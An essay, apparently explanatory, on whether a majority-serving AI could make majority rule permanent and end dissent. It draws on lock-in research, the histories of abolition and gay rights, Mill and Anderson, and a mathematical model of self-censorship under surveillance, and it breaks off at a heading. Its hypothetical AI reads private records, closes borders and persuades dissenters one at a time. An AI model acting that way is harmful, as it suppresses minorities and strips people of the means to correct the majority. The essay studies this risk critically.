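# Permanent Majority Rule Under Powerful AI and the Loss of Future Dissent

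## The claim that AI could make majority rule permanent

Permanent majority rule under powerful AI is a hypothetical outcome that worries some writers on AI. In this scenario, a very capable AI system faithfully does what most people in a population want, and in doing so removes the conditions that allow dissent, which means holding, voicing or acting on a view the majority rejects. Minorities can then no longer live differently, and the majority stops meeting the people who might one day have changed its mind. Nobody has built such a system, so the discussion draws on history, political philosophy, experiments on human behaviour and a fair amount of guesswork about future technology.

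Take a country in which 60 per cent of voters want a ban on assisted dying, and get one. Under an ordinary ban the practice goes on at the margins. A doctor and a patient come to a quiet understanding, a prosecutor decides not to charge a grieving husband, and people with enough money travel to Switzerland, where the law allows it. The other 40 per cent go on arguing, often from these very cases. Now hand the ban to a majority-serving AI, meaning a system that reliably does what most people currently want and has no aims of its own. The majority wants no assisted deaths, so the system reads the messages and the medical records and never looks the other way. The majority dislikes people evading the law abroad, so the border closes to them. And the majority would prefer its neighbours to agree with it, so the system talks to the 40 per cent, patiently and one at a time, until they are 20 per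 cent, then 5. Elections take place on schedule throughout. (A reader who favours such a ban can substitute a practice they would rather defend; nothing hangs on the choice.)

Most discussion of advanced AI focuses on two other dangers. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's statement of how its Claude models should behave, names both: a global takeover by AIs whose goals run contrary to humanity's, and an illegitimate seizure of power by a group of people using AI, possibly Anthropic's own employees. The assisted-dying country fits neither description. Its AI has no goals of its own, and the majority gained power by winning a vote. Anthropic asks its models to judge the legitimacy of power by process, accountability and transparency. The 60 per cent do well on process, since the company lists winning elections as an example of a fair one, and on transparency, since they can do everything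 in the open. Their accountability is less clear, because courts and elections still exist but now answer to a public whose opinions the AI has helped to form.

Lists of AI dangers tend to have no obvious place for permanent majority rule. *Here Are The Pathways*, a map of routes to lasting bad outcomes by someone starting an organisation on the subject, has entries for misaligned AI (AI whose aims differ from those its makers intended), coups, war between great powers, democratic backsliding and the concentration of power. It includes successfully aligning an AI with bad values only as one way a coup could happen. A commenter objected that the map left out the most important route short of extinction, in which an AI aligned with the wrong values permanently sets the world on a poor course. The writer agreed that the category was important. The commenter's example was a future in which other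 sentient beings are tormented forever for the mild convenience of comfortable people, something like factory farming on a larger scale. Such a future could exist without any voter complaining.

### Two meanings of democracy

Whether such an outcome threatens democracy, even though the majority gets what it voted for, depends on what "democracy" means. Masley's *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* distinguishes two meanings. In what he calls pluralist democracy, people with very different beliefs about how to live each have some control over how the state governs them, including the power to block some decisions, and none can force the others into a single ethical or religious way of life. In the United States, for example, a Christian majority elects governments but cannot make anyone go to church. What he calls homogenizing democracy aims to find the true values, which it assumes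 the majority holds openly or secretly, and then arrange everyone's life around them.

His example doesn't depend on AI. In a town that is 80 per cent Catholic and 10 per cent Muslim, the Muslims want to buy land for a mosque, and the town votes on everything anyone builds. Most voters believe Islam is a false religion that sends people to hell, so the mosque probably never gets built, even though nobody has cheated or broken a rule.

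The fear of permanent majority rule concerns democracy in the homogenizing sense, in which a majority imposes its way of life on everyone. If 80 per cent of a town voted against having a mosque, an AI that took the vote as its instruction would prevent even a prayer room in a garage. Masley would rather see communities with sharply different outlooks each have powerful models of their own, so that the majority has no single system through which to impose its will. But the boundary between the two kinds of democracy isn't clean. Masley also wants citizens to have democratic control over whether their neighbours own nuclear weapons, and assisted dying falls somewhere between that case and the mosque. One reader replied under the essay that ordinary voters don't accept the distinction, because someone who wants fast food banned doesn't see the demand as ridiculous by democratic standards.

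### The argument in six steps

Laid out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. Some views that majorities hold are mistaken.
2. Dissent has corrected such views in the past.
3. Dissent needs certain conditions: privacy, gaps in enforcement, somewhere else to go, and people whose minds nobody has yet won over.
4. A majority-serving AI could remove those conditions.
5. The majority, or the AI acting for it, would remove them.
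6. Nothing would later restore them.

The early steps are more plausible than the later ones. Someone who was certain of the first three and gave each of the last three an 80 per cent chance, assuming the steps before it were true, would put the chance that all six are true at about 50 per cent.

The claim that majorities are sometimes mistaken (step 1) is hard to deny in general but difficult to show in a particular case. Polls can establish what most people think, but showing that they are mistaken takes a factual or moral argument. Masley gives an example of each. He says that an AI that represented the median American would be unsure about evolution, and that more Americans have a favourable than an unfavourable opinion of Jefferson Davis, who led the slaveholding Confederacy in the US Civil War. He allows that many people may not know who Davis was, or may be confusing him with Thomas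 Jefferson. That hardly helps if an AI follows public opinion, since a confused preference counts as much as a considered one.

Historians would have to settle whether dissenters did the correcting (step 2), and they may find that dissenters mattered less than the argument requires. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, the philosopher William MacAskill holds that moral progress often depends on open debate, which pressures people to justify their views against opposing ones. But he also raises the possibility, borrowed from the physicist Max Planck's view of science, that older people mostly keep their opinions and progress comes when they die and newcomers replace them. Technology may also change moral views. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman suggest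 that farming probably made people more accepting of hierarchy, and they credit the printing press with a significant part in the spread of Protestantism. If new generations and inventions drive most moral change, silencing dissenters does less harm than step 2 implies. Moral change might still stop, however, because a generation designed to agree with its parents would bring no new views, and MacAskill expects people to become able to choose the preferences of the AIs they build and perhaps of their own children.

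The evidence on the conditions of dissent (step 3) comes from psychology, sociology and the history of persecuted groups. There is plenty of it, because people have already lived with very little privacy or refuge. It can show that privacy and refuge help dissenters, but it is harder to show that dissent ends without them. Having "somewhere else to go" may also matter to people who never leave. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because they could see richer and happier societies outside it.

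Step 4 is about capability, so tests of present systems bear on it, together with some extrapolation. In the mechanism Anthropic describes, people who grabbed power in the past needed soldiers, officials and compliant citizens, and failed when enough of these refused. AI could remove that check by doing their work. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) extends the point to taxes and labour. Governments answer to citizens largely because they depend on them, and states that live off oil tend to be less accountable. The paper adds that AI surveillance and predictive enforcement allow a state to suppress dissent more selectively and at lower cost, and that some such risks persist however well developers align their models. Both accounts chiefly concern a small group of rulers. A majority of 60 per cent can already supply plenty of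 labour and tax revenue. AI would let it do without reluctant officials and expensive investigations, but this is a smaller change than AI would make for a would-be dictator.

Being able to remove dissent is one thing and doing it is another. On step 5, Cederborg, in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, gives a reason to think that a majority would need very little motive. (An alignment target is whatever an AI's makers design it to serve.) Cederborg imagines a powerful AI that follows the Condorcet criterion, a standard from voting theory: if one option beats every other in head-to-head votes, that option wins. Suppose that 51 per cent of people agree about everything, and think it would be sort of nice if the AI hurt the other 49 per cent as much as possible. Hurting them beats every alternative by 51 to 49, so the AI does it. Strength of feeling never enters the count.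 (This AI works from predictions of what people would want on reflection, but the arithmetic is the same with ballots.)

Cederborg points out that the same criterion does no such damage in ordinary politics, because no one there can suddenly start oppressing nearly half the population without sacrifice or risk, and a majority that barely cares will not vote for a civil war. Real majorities are also rarely so united. The 60 per cent who oppose assisted dying will split over taxes, and quite possibly over closing the border. Still, the mechanism applies in milder cases, because a faint preference for enforcement is enough when enforcement requires no sacrifice. One remedy Cederborg examines has each person's representative bargain as though a lottery would settle the vote, so that even a small minority might get its way. A lukewarm majority then backs down at once, but the rule also gives the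 most bargaining power to whoever wants to inflict the worst harm on everyone else.

MacAskill explains why people who care deeply about their values might want to make them permanent. A later society could abandon those values, and a convinced majority may think it reckless to leave that possibility open. He lists historical purges, including the crusade of 1209 to 1229, which Pope Innocent III launched to eradicate the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. About 200,000 Cathars died. But most of his other examples involve monarchs and dictators, so cases involving elected majorities would be a better test of step 5.

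Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that perhaps almost nobody would set up an institution to pursue a goal they could not later change. They also note that no one has to decide on permanence at the outset. A group can secure a few decades of stability and use that time to arrange a few more centuries.

Step 6, that nothing would restore dissent, is a forecast that no past case can settle. Finnveden and colleagues attribute the end of earlier regimes to foreign intervention, ageing and death, technological or social changes that favoured new values, and rebellion from inside. They argue that all of these could lose their force and that lock-in for millions of years is technically feasible, which leaves open whether anyone will create it. If step 6 holds, the minority also loses a reason to tolerate defeat. Tocqueville wrote in *Democracy in America* that all parties in the United States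 of the 1830s accepted the majority's rights because each hoped to use them later.

### What "permanent" means here

The usual term for the end state is value lock-in. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define its worldwide form as a change from a time when powerful actors might end up adopting any of many different values to a time, after some event, when all of them hold values within a far smaller range and there is very little chance that any will later move outside it. That chance is roughly what a supremely well-informed observer would estimate after watching millions of civilisations like ours, rather than any one person's guess. They are thinking of spans of millions of years or more, but a minority has reason to worry about much shorter ones.

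In *The precipice*, a book on threats to humanity's long-term future, Ord (2020) classes as an existential catastrophe a world in which civilisation survives but stays locked into a terrible form, with little or no value. He describes lock-in as a state in which key aspects of civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues reject that wording because it depends on who is able to make the change. Applying it requires specifying which beings have which options, and this is unclear when designers created some of those beings to dislike certain changes.

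The difference matters especially for majorities. Voters in the assisted-dying country are free to repeal the ban at the next election but won't, so "almost impossible to change" is a strange description of their position. Under the definition by probability, the values behind the ban are locked in once any move away from them has become very unlikely, even if voters are free to make it. MacAskill prefers that definition for much the same reason. He counts people in power who could change their views but never do among the central cases the term should cover.

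Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that their definition of lock-in covers both a society that rashly fixed its first guess and one that thought for a long time, stays open to argument and is simply unlikely to change its mind. This is a serious limitation when the definition is applied to majority rule. Ninety-five per cent of people might agree after a century of open argument, or because an AI wore down those who disagreed, and most people would want to call only the second case a disaster.

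The ruling group, the policy, or the values behind it could each become permanent. The party that passed the ban might hold office forever. Or governments might change while the ban remains, as it would if an AI enforced a constitution that contained it. In MacAskill's sketch of how that could work, the AI has the constitution as its goal, and its operators store copies of the AI in several places and occasionally reload the original to check that its successors have not drifted. Or the party and the ban might both disappear while the conviction behind them, such as the belief that no one may ever choose the time of a death, persists and leads to new laws as medicine changes. MacAskill thinks the persistence of values matters much more than the persistence of any person or regime, and if a set of values includes a procedure for revising itself, he counts that procedure as part of the set.

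Majority rule could last forever as a procedure without any of this happening. The goals that Finnveden and colleagues say an AI might preserve include making sure that future decisions are democratic and always doing what a particular group of people would have wanted. The first goal fixes only a method, while the second fixes the wishes of whoever was in the group. Finnveden and colleagues think it is plausibly good for an institution to resist every kind of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. But voting can bring change only while some voters might come to want something else, and in the assisted-dying country the AI has been talking to those voters one at a time.

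## How minority moral views became majority views

Voters have often changed their minds, and on a few moral questions historians can trace a view's spread from a handful of people to most of a country. The records are unusually full for slavery and same-sex relationships. In both cases, people with power tried to stop the new view from spreading and failed. Their methods and the reasons they failed bear on whether a majority with better tools would succeed.

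### Slavery

In 1688 four Quakers from Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote what Mueller, in *Protest, 1688*, calls the first organised protest against slavery in the Americas. Quakers were a Protestant group who had been persecuted themselves, but many of them owned slaves. The four men appealed to the Golden Rule, arguing that since no Quaker would want thieves to carry him off and sell him, no Quaker should buy people whom thieves had carried off. Their local meeting passed the paper up to a quarterly meeting, which found it "of too great a weight for this meeting to determine" and sent the men on to the yearly meeting, which also declined to judge. The paper was then forgotten until 1844.

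The Germantown protest against slavery was easily shelved, and nobody had to punish its writers. Its immediate impact was negligible, according to Milestone Documents' *A Minute against Slavery, Addressed to Germantown Monthly Meeting*. But by 1750 at least fifteen such statements had appeared in Britain and America, nearly all by Quakers, some of whom had probably never seen the first.

Benjamin Lay was a former sailor, just over four feet tall, who had kept a shop in Barbados and seen an enslaved man kill himself rather than take another whipping. When Lay reached Philadelphia in 1732, most Quakers there owned slaves, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The “Quaker Comet” Was the Greatest Abolitionist You’ve Never Heard Of*. Quaker overseers vetted members' publications and would never have approved his book against slavery, so he took it to his friend Benjamin Franklin, who printed it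 in 1738. That September, Lay stood up at the yearly meeting, denounced the slave owners, and ran a sword through a hollow book in which he had hidden a bladder of red juice, spattering those around him. The Quakers disowned him on the formal grounds that he had never truly been a Quaker and had obtained his travel papers irregularly, according to Kaharas's *Benjamin Lay*.

Expulsion didn't quieten him. He went on attending worship and arguing, and lived in a cave outside the city, where he grew his own food and made his own clothes so as to use nothing that slaves had produced. In 1758 the yearly meeting began to discipline members who traded in slaves, and Lay heard the news shortly before he died. Owning slaves remained acceptable for another 18 years. (All four meetings that had expelled him have since reversed the decision, the last of them in 2018, as Hardy (2018), in *Benjamin Lay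 ‘undisowned’ by four Meetings*, reports.)

It is hard to know how much of the change Lay caused. John Woolman, another Quaker campaigner of the time, never attacked other Friends in public and submitted everything he published to the official editors. Stricter overseers might have kept Lay's book from being printed, but to prevent the change they would also have had to recognize the danger in Woolman's writing.

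In London, an all-Quaker committee against the slave trade, formed in 1783, got little public attention because of prejudice against religious dissenters, according to Gloucestershire County Council. In May 1787, nine Quakers and three Anglicans met in a printing shop and founded a new society. Quakers could not sit in Parliament, so the society's main spokesman was William Wilberforce, an evangelical Anglican who could. Harmer records that the founders also limited their aim to the trade, rejecting a proposal by Granville Sharp, one of the Anglicans, to attack slavery itself as well. Mass petitions followed, and Parliament banned the trade in 1807.

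American abolitionists met rougher treatment. In the summer of 1835 the American Anti-Slavery Society posted large numbers of pamphlets to the South. On the night of 29 July a group of men broke into the Charleston post office and took the sacks of abolitionist mail. The next night they burned the pamphlets in front of about 2,000 people, roughly a seventh of the city's white population, as the historian Richard John recounts on BackStory's *How Much Is Too Much*. The postmaster general, Amos Kendall, soon let Charleston's postmaster hold such pamphlets back. Kendall admitted that he had no legal power to keep them out of the mail, but he wrote in a letter included in USPS's *Amos Kendall*, "I cannot sanction, and will not condemn the steps you have taken." President Andrew Jackson later asked Congress for "severe penalties" for posting such material, but the Senate declined, according to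 the Library of America (2016). In 1836 Congress instead made it an offence for postmasters to interfere with mail as Charleston's had done, but Southern postmasters ignored the law, as Trish Kaufmann notes.

The censorship largely worked in the South. It failed nationally because the presses, donors and most readers were in the North, out of the mob's reach, and so were escaped slaves who could describe what they had fled.

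Abolitionists next targeted Congress, sending it more than 130,000 petitions to end slavery in the city of Washington in 1837–38 alone. The House of Representatives had already resolved, in May 1836, to set aside all petitions about slavery without hearing them. This "gag rule" turned a quarrel about slavery into one about the right to petition. The National Archives' *Struggles over Slavery* describes how Northern members gradually came to oppose the rule on that ground, whatever they thought of slavery. The House repealed it in 1844 by 108 votes to 80 (Gruberg, 2009, *Gag Rule in Congress*). The Senate had rejected a formal gag for fear of making abolitionists into champions of civil liberties, according to Gigafact (2021), and instead used a complicated delaying procedure to keep petitions from a hearing.

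None of this ended American slavery, which took a civil war.

Calling abolition a minority view is also slightly odd, because it was one only among the people whose views counted. In the Barbados that Lay knew, almost nine in ten people were slaves. We have no polls, but it's safe to assume that most of them disapproved of slavery. An AI that served the majority would have the same problem, because someone would have to decide whose views it counted.

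### Same-sex relationships

In about 1785 the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, wrote an essay on sex between men, which was then a hanging offence in England. He argued that it harmed nobody who consented to it and that the state had no good reason to punish it. Bentham feared for his reputation and kept the essay to himself. Like the Germantown protest, it lay among old papers for well over a century, and it first appeared in print in 1978.

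Sodomy carried the death penalty in English law until 1861 and remained a crime until 1967. Every American state had a sodomy law until Illinois repealed its own in 1961. People broke these laws all the time, and police enforced them unevenly. Some writers think reform depended on this. People could still lose a job, a family or a home because of the laws, and most gay people kept quiet.

In 1953 a small group in Los Angeles began publishing *ONE*, one of the first American magazines for gay readers. The city's postmaster, Otto Olesen, refused to carry the October 1954 issue, calling it obscene, and two federal courts agreed with him. In January 1958 the Supreme Court reversed them in a single sentence, without hearing oral argument. *One, Inc. v. Olesen* is an obscure case, but it had a large practical effect because a magazine sent by post can reach someone in a small town who has never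 knowingly met another gay person. Olesen had used much the same method as the Charleston postmaster, but this time the publisher could appeal to judges who did not depend on local opinion and whose orders postmasters obeyed.

The Supreme Court upheld sodomy laws in 1986, struck them down in 2003, and opened marriage to same-sex couples nationwide in 2015. In 1996, 27 per cent of Americans thought the law should recognise such marriages, according to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026). Support reached 71 per cent in 2022 and 2023. Winning a majority evidently doesn't settle a question for good, since support had slipped to 65 per cent by May 2026 and, among Republicans, fell from 55 per cent to 37 in about four years.

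### Interracial marriage

American opinion on marriage between Black and white people moved even further. Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021) puts approval at 4 per cent in 1958 and 94 per cent in 2021. The Supreme Court struck down the remaining bans in 1967, but only 20 per cent of Americans approved a year later, and a majority did not approve until 1997.

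The series also allows a rough check on MacAskill's suggestion, borrowed from Planck, that moral views change mainly because older people die. In 1991 no age group had an approval rate above 64 per cent. In 2021 the rate was 91 per cent among people aged 50 or over, all of whom had been at least 20 in 1991. Deaths and immigration could explain some of that gap, and some people may have become more reluctant to tell a pollster that they disapproved. But a great many adults must have changed their minds. On this question at least, persuasion and experience caused much of the change that Planck's theory would attribute to older people dying.

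### The stages, and what would have stopped them

In these histories, someone first doubts the accepted view in private, and then a small group begins to live by the new one. These groups find each other and argue in public, and then the law changes. The order varies. Interracial marriage became legal decades before most people approved of it, and enslaved people did not need to start by privately doubting slavery. The stages are still useful for sorting the methods that opponents of the new views used, because those methods differed from stage to stage. The entries in the last column of the table are guesswork.

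| Stage | What opponents tried | Why it failed | What might have worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private doubt | Hanging and disgrace, which kept Bentham silent | Other people had the same thought later | Finding doubters early and talking them round |
| A small group lives by the view | Expelling Lay; sodomy laws | Lay could feed himself nearby; police could not watch every bedroom | Detecting every breach and leaving nowhere to live outside the group |
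| Contact between groups | Burning mail in Charleston; refusing to post *ONE* | Northern presses were out of reach; judges overruled Olesen | Filtering all messages, everywhere, with no appeal |
| Public argument | Vetting Quaker books; the gag rule | Franklin printed Lay anyway; the gag angered people who cared about petitions | Control of every printer; quiet delay of the Senate's kind |
| Legal change | Keeping Quakers out of Parliament | They found Anglican allies | Putting the existing law beyond amendment |

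No one in 1738 or 1835 had the means to do most of what might have suppressed dissent. No overseer could read every manuscript in Pennsylvania, and South Carolina could not send policemen to Boston. A majority-serving AI that controlled a whole country's communications would have neither problem.

Conspicuous suppression also tended to backfire. Lehman and Phelps, in *Gag Rule*, conclude that public outcry over the gag helped the antislavery cause. The shelving of the Germantown protest and the Senate's delays provoked no comparable outcry, and software that showed dissenting messages to fewer people would be even less noticeable.

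### Why dissent might be worth keeping

John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of dissent in *On Liberty* (1859). An opinion that the majority silences may be true, and anyone who silences it assumes the majority cannot be wrong. It may also be mostly false but contain some truth that the accepted opinion lacks. Even when the accepted opinion is entirely true, people who never hear it challenged come to hold it as a prejudice and eventually stop understanding what it means.

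An AI could play devil's advocate by giving any voter who asked the case against the assisted-dying ban, but this may not fully resolve the last worry. Mill insisted that people hear opposing arguments from those who actually believe them, because nobody else will put them at full strength. It is unclear whether that holds for a machine that argues better than any human. Mill also cared about seeing opinions put into practice, and a devil's advocate doesn't live by the opinion it defends. Since nobody has worked out the best way to live, he wanted societies to permit "experiments of living" and see how they turned out.

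Mill called the saying that truth always triumphs over persecution one of those "pleasant falsehoods". He wrote that the Reformation had broken out at least twenty times before Luther and failed each time, and the Cathars were among his examples. He thought the one real advantage of a true opinion is that people keep rediscovering it until one rediscovery comes in a period mild enough for it to survive. The fifteen later protests against slavery fit that description well. If permanent majority rule is possible, such a period might never come.

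The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has turned Mill's experiments in living into a test of whether a moral change is progress. Judging past changes by present values is difficult because the changes produced those values. *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (Anderson, 2023) proposes judging a change by how it came about. If people changed their views by reducing their biases, or by trying a new way of living and learning from it, that is a reason to think the change was an improvement.

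Anderson's main case is slavery. According to Examining Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she holds that working out that slavery was wrong took many years, many kinds of people, and action as well as debate among white philosophers. The experiments continued after emancipation. In *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), she studies how Haiti, Jamaica and the United States each tried systems of free labour, and how freed people contested the terms. She thinks systematic bias is more likely to come to light when everyone affected can help design such an experiment and interpret the results. In Jamaica, for example, planters took the fall in sugar output after emancipation as proof of failure, but many freed people had left the plantations to farm for themselves, which was no sign that emancipation had failed.

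Schliesser (2024), in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*, notes how personal the idea of an experiment in living was in Anderson's earlier work on Mill, where the model was Mill's own life. An experiment that one person can run alone is more robust than one that needs a farm, a wage and tolerant neighbours. In the country that bans assisted dying, even one person acting alone could not run the experiment, and voters would never see up close what the banned practice was like.

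Anderson's test has a weakness, because someone must decide which processes reduce bias, and a confident majority will say that its own does. Still, the test rules out some cases fairly clearly. If a consensus exists because one side could not try out its ideas or could not report what it found, the way the consensus formed is no reason to trust it.

### Is our own society making a mistake?

*The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (Williams, 2015) gives two reasons to doubt that big moral mistakes like those of 1738 are all behind us. The first is an induction from history. Almost every known society has done something monstrous while thinking well of itself. The Romans, for example, congratulated themselves on having given up human sacrifice while they still owned slaves and crucified people. It would be a surprising coincidence if the present generation were the first to get everything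 right.

His second reason is that small chances of error add up. Suppose someone is 95 per cent sure, on each of fifteen independent moral questions such as abortion, prisons, world poverty and killing animals for food, that society isn't making a catastrophic mistake. The chance that it is making none is 0.95 to the fifteenth power, or about 46 per cent. So a person can be confident on every question and still think society is probably making at least one catastrophic mistake.

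The figure depends heavily on the inputs. At 99 per cent confidence per question, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls from 54 per cent to 14. The fifteen answers may also not be independent. If the same habits of thought produced them all, they may tend to be right or wrong together, which would make it more likely that all are right. Williams points out that some possible mistakes exclude each other, which has the opposite effect. Society can't be punishing the same criminal both too harshly and too leniently, so the probabilities of those two mistakes add up. He also assumes that there are moral truths, which some philosophers deny. The inductive argument seems the stronger of the two, because it doesn't depend on numerical estimates.

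Williams concludes that a society should try to find its mistakes faster and keep itself able to change course. His example of what to avoid is the Corwin Amendment, which Congress passed in 1861, hoping to prevent civil war. If the states had ratified it, the federal government could never have abolished slavery, and no later amendment could have restored that power. But Williams only partly supports people who fear AI surveillance, because he would consider sacrificing some privacy to let researchers collect more social and psychological data for the sake of faster moral progress.

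### Would abolition have happened anyway?

Even if abolition was inevitable, silencing Lay and the London committee would have done terrible harm by delaying it, and if it was not inevitable, slavery might have lasted.

MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that the abolition of slavery was far from inevitable. He draws on the historian Christopher Brown, who argued in an interview for 80,000 Hours that many civilisations practised slavery and some of their members questioned it, but a lasting and successful moral campaign against it arose only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. If abolition had been inevitable, we would expect several such campaigns, so that another could have succeeded if the first had failed. Brown also thinks the timing owed a good deal to the American Revolution, after which abolition offered Britons a way to restore their "moral capital", according to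 the Revolution 250 Podcast's summary of his book of that name. Ending slavery was also expensive for Britain, whose government paid slave owners £20 million in compensation in the 1830s, around 40 per cent of its annual spending.

Other historians give the campaigners less credit. The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain abolished the slave trade and then slavery as the Caribbean sugar economy declined and industrial interests became dominant. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave economy was still growing when Parliament banned the trade, and the decline theory has looked weaker since. Some historians instead emphasise the role of enslaved people, who began to free themselves by revolt in Haiti in 1791 without help from the London campaigners.

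Brown's argument from rarity is also weaker than it looks. Industrialisation began in only one country too, and that alone doesn't make it a fluke. If a mass campaign needed cheap print, petitions and a parliament that noticed them, it could hardly have started much earlier, and once the British campaign had succeeded, nobody had the chance to start one independently. The safest reading is probably that the date of abolition was highly contingent and that its eventual success was somewhat contingent. Losing dissent would still be serious, because a delay from 1807 to, say, 1907 would have meant several more generations of slavery.

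### The causes that lost, and the ones that should have

Selection bias is a large problem for everything above. This section uses slavery, same-sex relationships and interracial marriage as examples because the dissenters won and most readers are glad they did. Looking only at such cases would make dissent seem to lead to progress even if it usually doesn't.

Eugenics went through the same stages. Francis Galton coined the word in 1883 and had few followers at first. Eugenicists formed societies, founded journals, argued in public and changed the law, and they thought of themselves as ahead of their time. In 1927 the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilisation by eight votes to one, and American doctors eventually sterilised more than 60,000 people under such laws. Campaigners against alcohol also spent decades in the minority before winning a constitutional ban in 1919. Evan Williams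 finds it astonishing that Congress wrote the ban into the Constitution, when it could have taken the power to ban alcohol and left the choice to later legislators, who would know how Prohibition had turned out. The country repealed the ban in 1933. Most minority views never win this much support, and nobody writes their history.

Knowing who holds a minority moral view doesn't help much in predicting whether the majority will come to share it. Many American abolitionists also campaigned against drink. Benjamin Lay refused to eat meat as firmly as he refused to use the products of slavery, and nearly three centuries later most people agree with him about slavery but not about meat. His neighbours had no way to tell which of his views would prevail, and people today are no better placed. According to Gallup, the share of Americans who find changing one's gender morally acceptable fell from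 46 per cent in 2021 to 38 per cent in 2026, and both sides expect later generations to vindicate them.

The histories support the claim that a few dissenters have been right about something enormous and that nobody can tell in advance which ones are right, but not the stronger claim that dissenters are usually right. On that view, the reason to protect dissent is the same whether the new idea is good or bad, since a society needs dissenters both to propose abolition and to resist eugenics. In 1927 the only Supreme Court justice who voted against sterilisation was Pierce Butler, the Court's only Catholic, and he wrote no opinion. Ten years later a poll for *Fortune* magazine found that about two-thirds of Americans favoured sterilising people they called mental defectives. An AI built that year to serve the majority would have carried out sterilisation thoroughly, and it would have had to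 win over or silence many Catholics, whom educated people at the time tended to regard as backward.

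## Surveillance and self-censorship

Surveillance matters more to a quiet sympathiser than to an open dissenter like Benjamin Lay, because a person who thinks someone is listening may stop talking even to friends. The Quaker overseers who expelled Lay could easily notice him, but not a member who agreed with him and said so only to a friend or two. Researchers call this silencing a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful or harmless speech and conduct because they fear being watched or punished.

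### A model of who keeps quiet

*Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest, 2025) models the choice to speak or keep quiet mathematically. Each person has a desired level of dissent, δ, from 0 (none) to 1 (the maximum), and a boldness, β, which is how much they care about expressing that dissent compared with avoiding punishment. They choose how much dissent to express, a, between 0 and δ. The authority, which could be a government, an employer or a social media platform, sets its tolerance τ (the level of dissent it lets pass), the severity of its punishments ψ, and its surveillance ν, from 0 to 1.

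The chance that the authority observes an act is ν + (1 − ν)a. Without surveillance (ν = 0), the chance is a, which is higher for a march than for a remark. With full surveillance (ν = 1), the chance is 1, however mild the act.

A person's payoff is β(1 − δ + a), minus any punishment. The authority's payoff is −α times everyone's total dissent, where α is how much it minds dissent, minus the total punishment it hands out. The authority therefore wants people not to dissent, but would also rather not punish them.

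Suppose the authority imposes the same penalty, ψ, for anything it sees above its tolerance. Someone who wants to go further than that has two sensible options. They can stop at τ, which is safe and worth β(1 − δ + τ). Or they can say everything they want to, which is worth β minus the expected punishment, ψ[ν + (1 − ν)δ]. Speaking out is the better choice when δ is above the threshold

d = (βτ + νψ) / (β − (1 − ν)ψ)

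as long as β is greater than (1 − ν)ψ. If it isn't, the person never defies the authority. The table works this out for people with a boldness of 2, when tolerance is 0.2 and severity is 1.

| Surveillance ν | Threshold d | Someone who wants 0.5 | Someone who wants 0.65 | Someone who wants 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | speaks fully | speaks fully | speaks fully |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | drops to 0.2 | speaks fully | speaks fully |
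| 1 | 0.70 | drops to 0.2 | drops to 0.2 | speaks fully |

As surveillance rises, everyone between 0.45 and 0.70 limits their dissent to what the authority tolerates, even though the law and the penalties haven't changed. The person at 0.8 carries on. Surveillance makes no difference to someone at 1, because the authority would have noticed them anyway. In a country that bans assisted dying, the campaigner with a placard keeps campaigning, but the doctor who might have told a colleague that the ban had been cruel to one patient now keeps quiet.

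Deterring quiet, moderate rule-breakers may do more damage than it seems. Schneier's *Mass Surveillance Silences Minority Opinions* argues that laws on gay relationships and marijuana could change only because both were for a time illegal but increasingly tolerated, and people could see that nothing terrible had happened. Quiet, moderate rule-breakers supplied most of that evidence, and extra surveillance stops them first.

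If the punishment grows with the offence, strong dissenters tone themselves down instead of choosing between full defiance and retreat. With the same boldness and tolerance but a severity of 3, nobody expresses dissent above about 0.41 when surveillance is 0.1, or about 0.27 when it is 0.5. Small offences remain worth the risk. Daymude and colleagues think this fits China, where the "lying flat" meme of 2021, a mild protest against overwork, spread mostly online, where little was at stake.

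### Silence without punishment

The authority can always silence everyone by tolerating no dissent (τ = 0), detecting all of it (ν = 1) and threatening a penalty at least as large as the highest product of boldness (β) and desired dissent (δ) in the population. For example, a penalty of 2 is enough if nobody has a boldness above 2 or a desired dissent above 1. Everyone can see that the penalty for speaking outweighs the benefit, so no one speaks and the authority never has to carry out its threat. An outside observer might then mistake the absence of imprisoned dissidents for a sign that everyone is content.

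The result depends on people believing the threat and not acting together. It also assumes that no one is bolder than the authority allowed for, though a fair number of people in history have died rather than give up their beliefs. Daymude and colleagues doubt that a real authority would begin with this policy, since it wouldn't know how bold people were and might not be able to introduce anything so extreme at once.

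A simulated authority starts with a moderate policy and adjusts it by trial and error. Each round it makes a small random change to its tolerance, severity or surveillance, and keeps the change if its total costs don't rise. In one run, with 100,000 people and an average boldness of 2, punishing almost everybody was too costly, so the authority raised its tolerance until, by about round 250, it allowed all dissent. Then it lowered its tolerance slightly, and the strongest dissenters moderated what they said to stay within the limit, since they gave up very little by doing so. It kept lowering the limit while raising severity and surveillance, and by the time the rules were harsh, there were few people left to punish. By round 5,000 it had silenced nearly everyone.

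With an average boldness of 8, the authority found no such policy in the same number of rounds and kept tolerating almost everything. Early resistance matters because it makes each step towards repression harder before most people have given in. Daymude and colleagues mention the backlash against Green Dam, filtering software that China planned in 2009, and against Microsoft's Recall feature. Both projects were long delayed but eventually returned in modified form.

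These examples illustrate the model but do not test it. The Santa Fe Institute's *Boldness is key to avoiding self-censorship, model shows* reports that the researchers lack the data to test it properly, because there is no way to predict what people would have said without an authority over them.

### What researchers have measured

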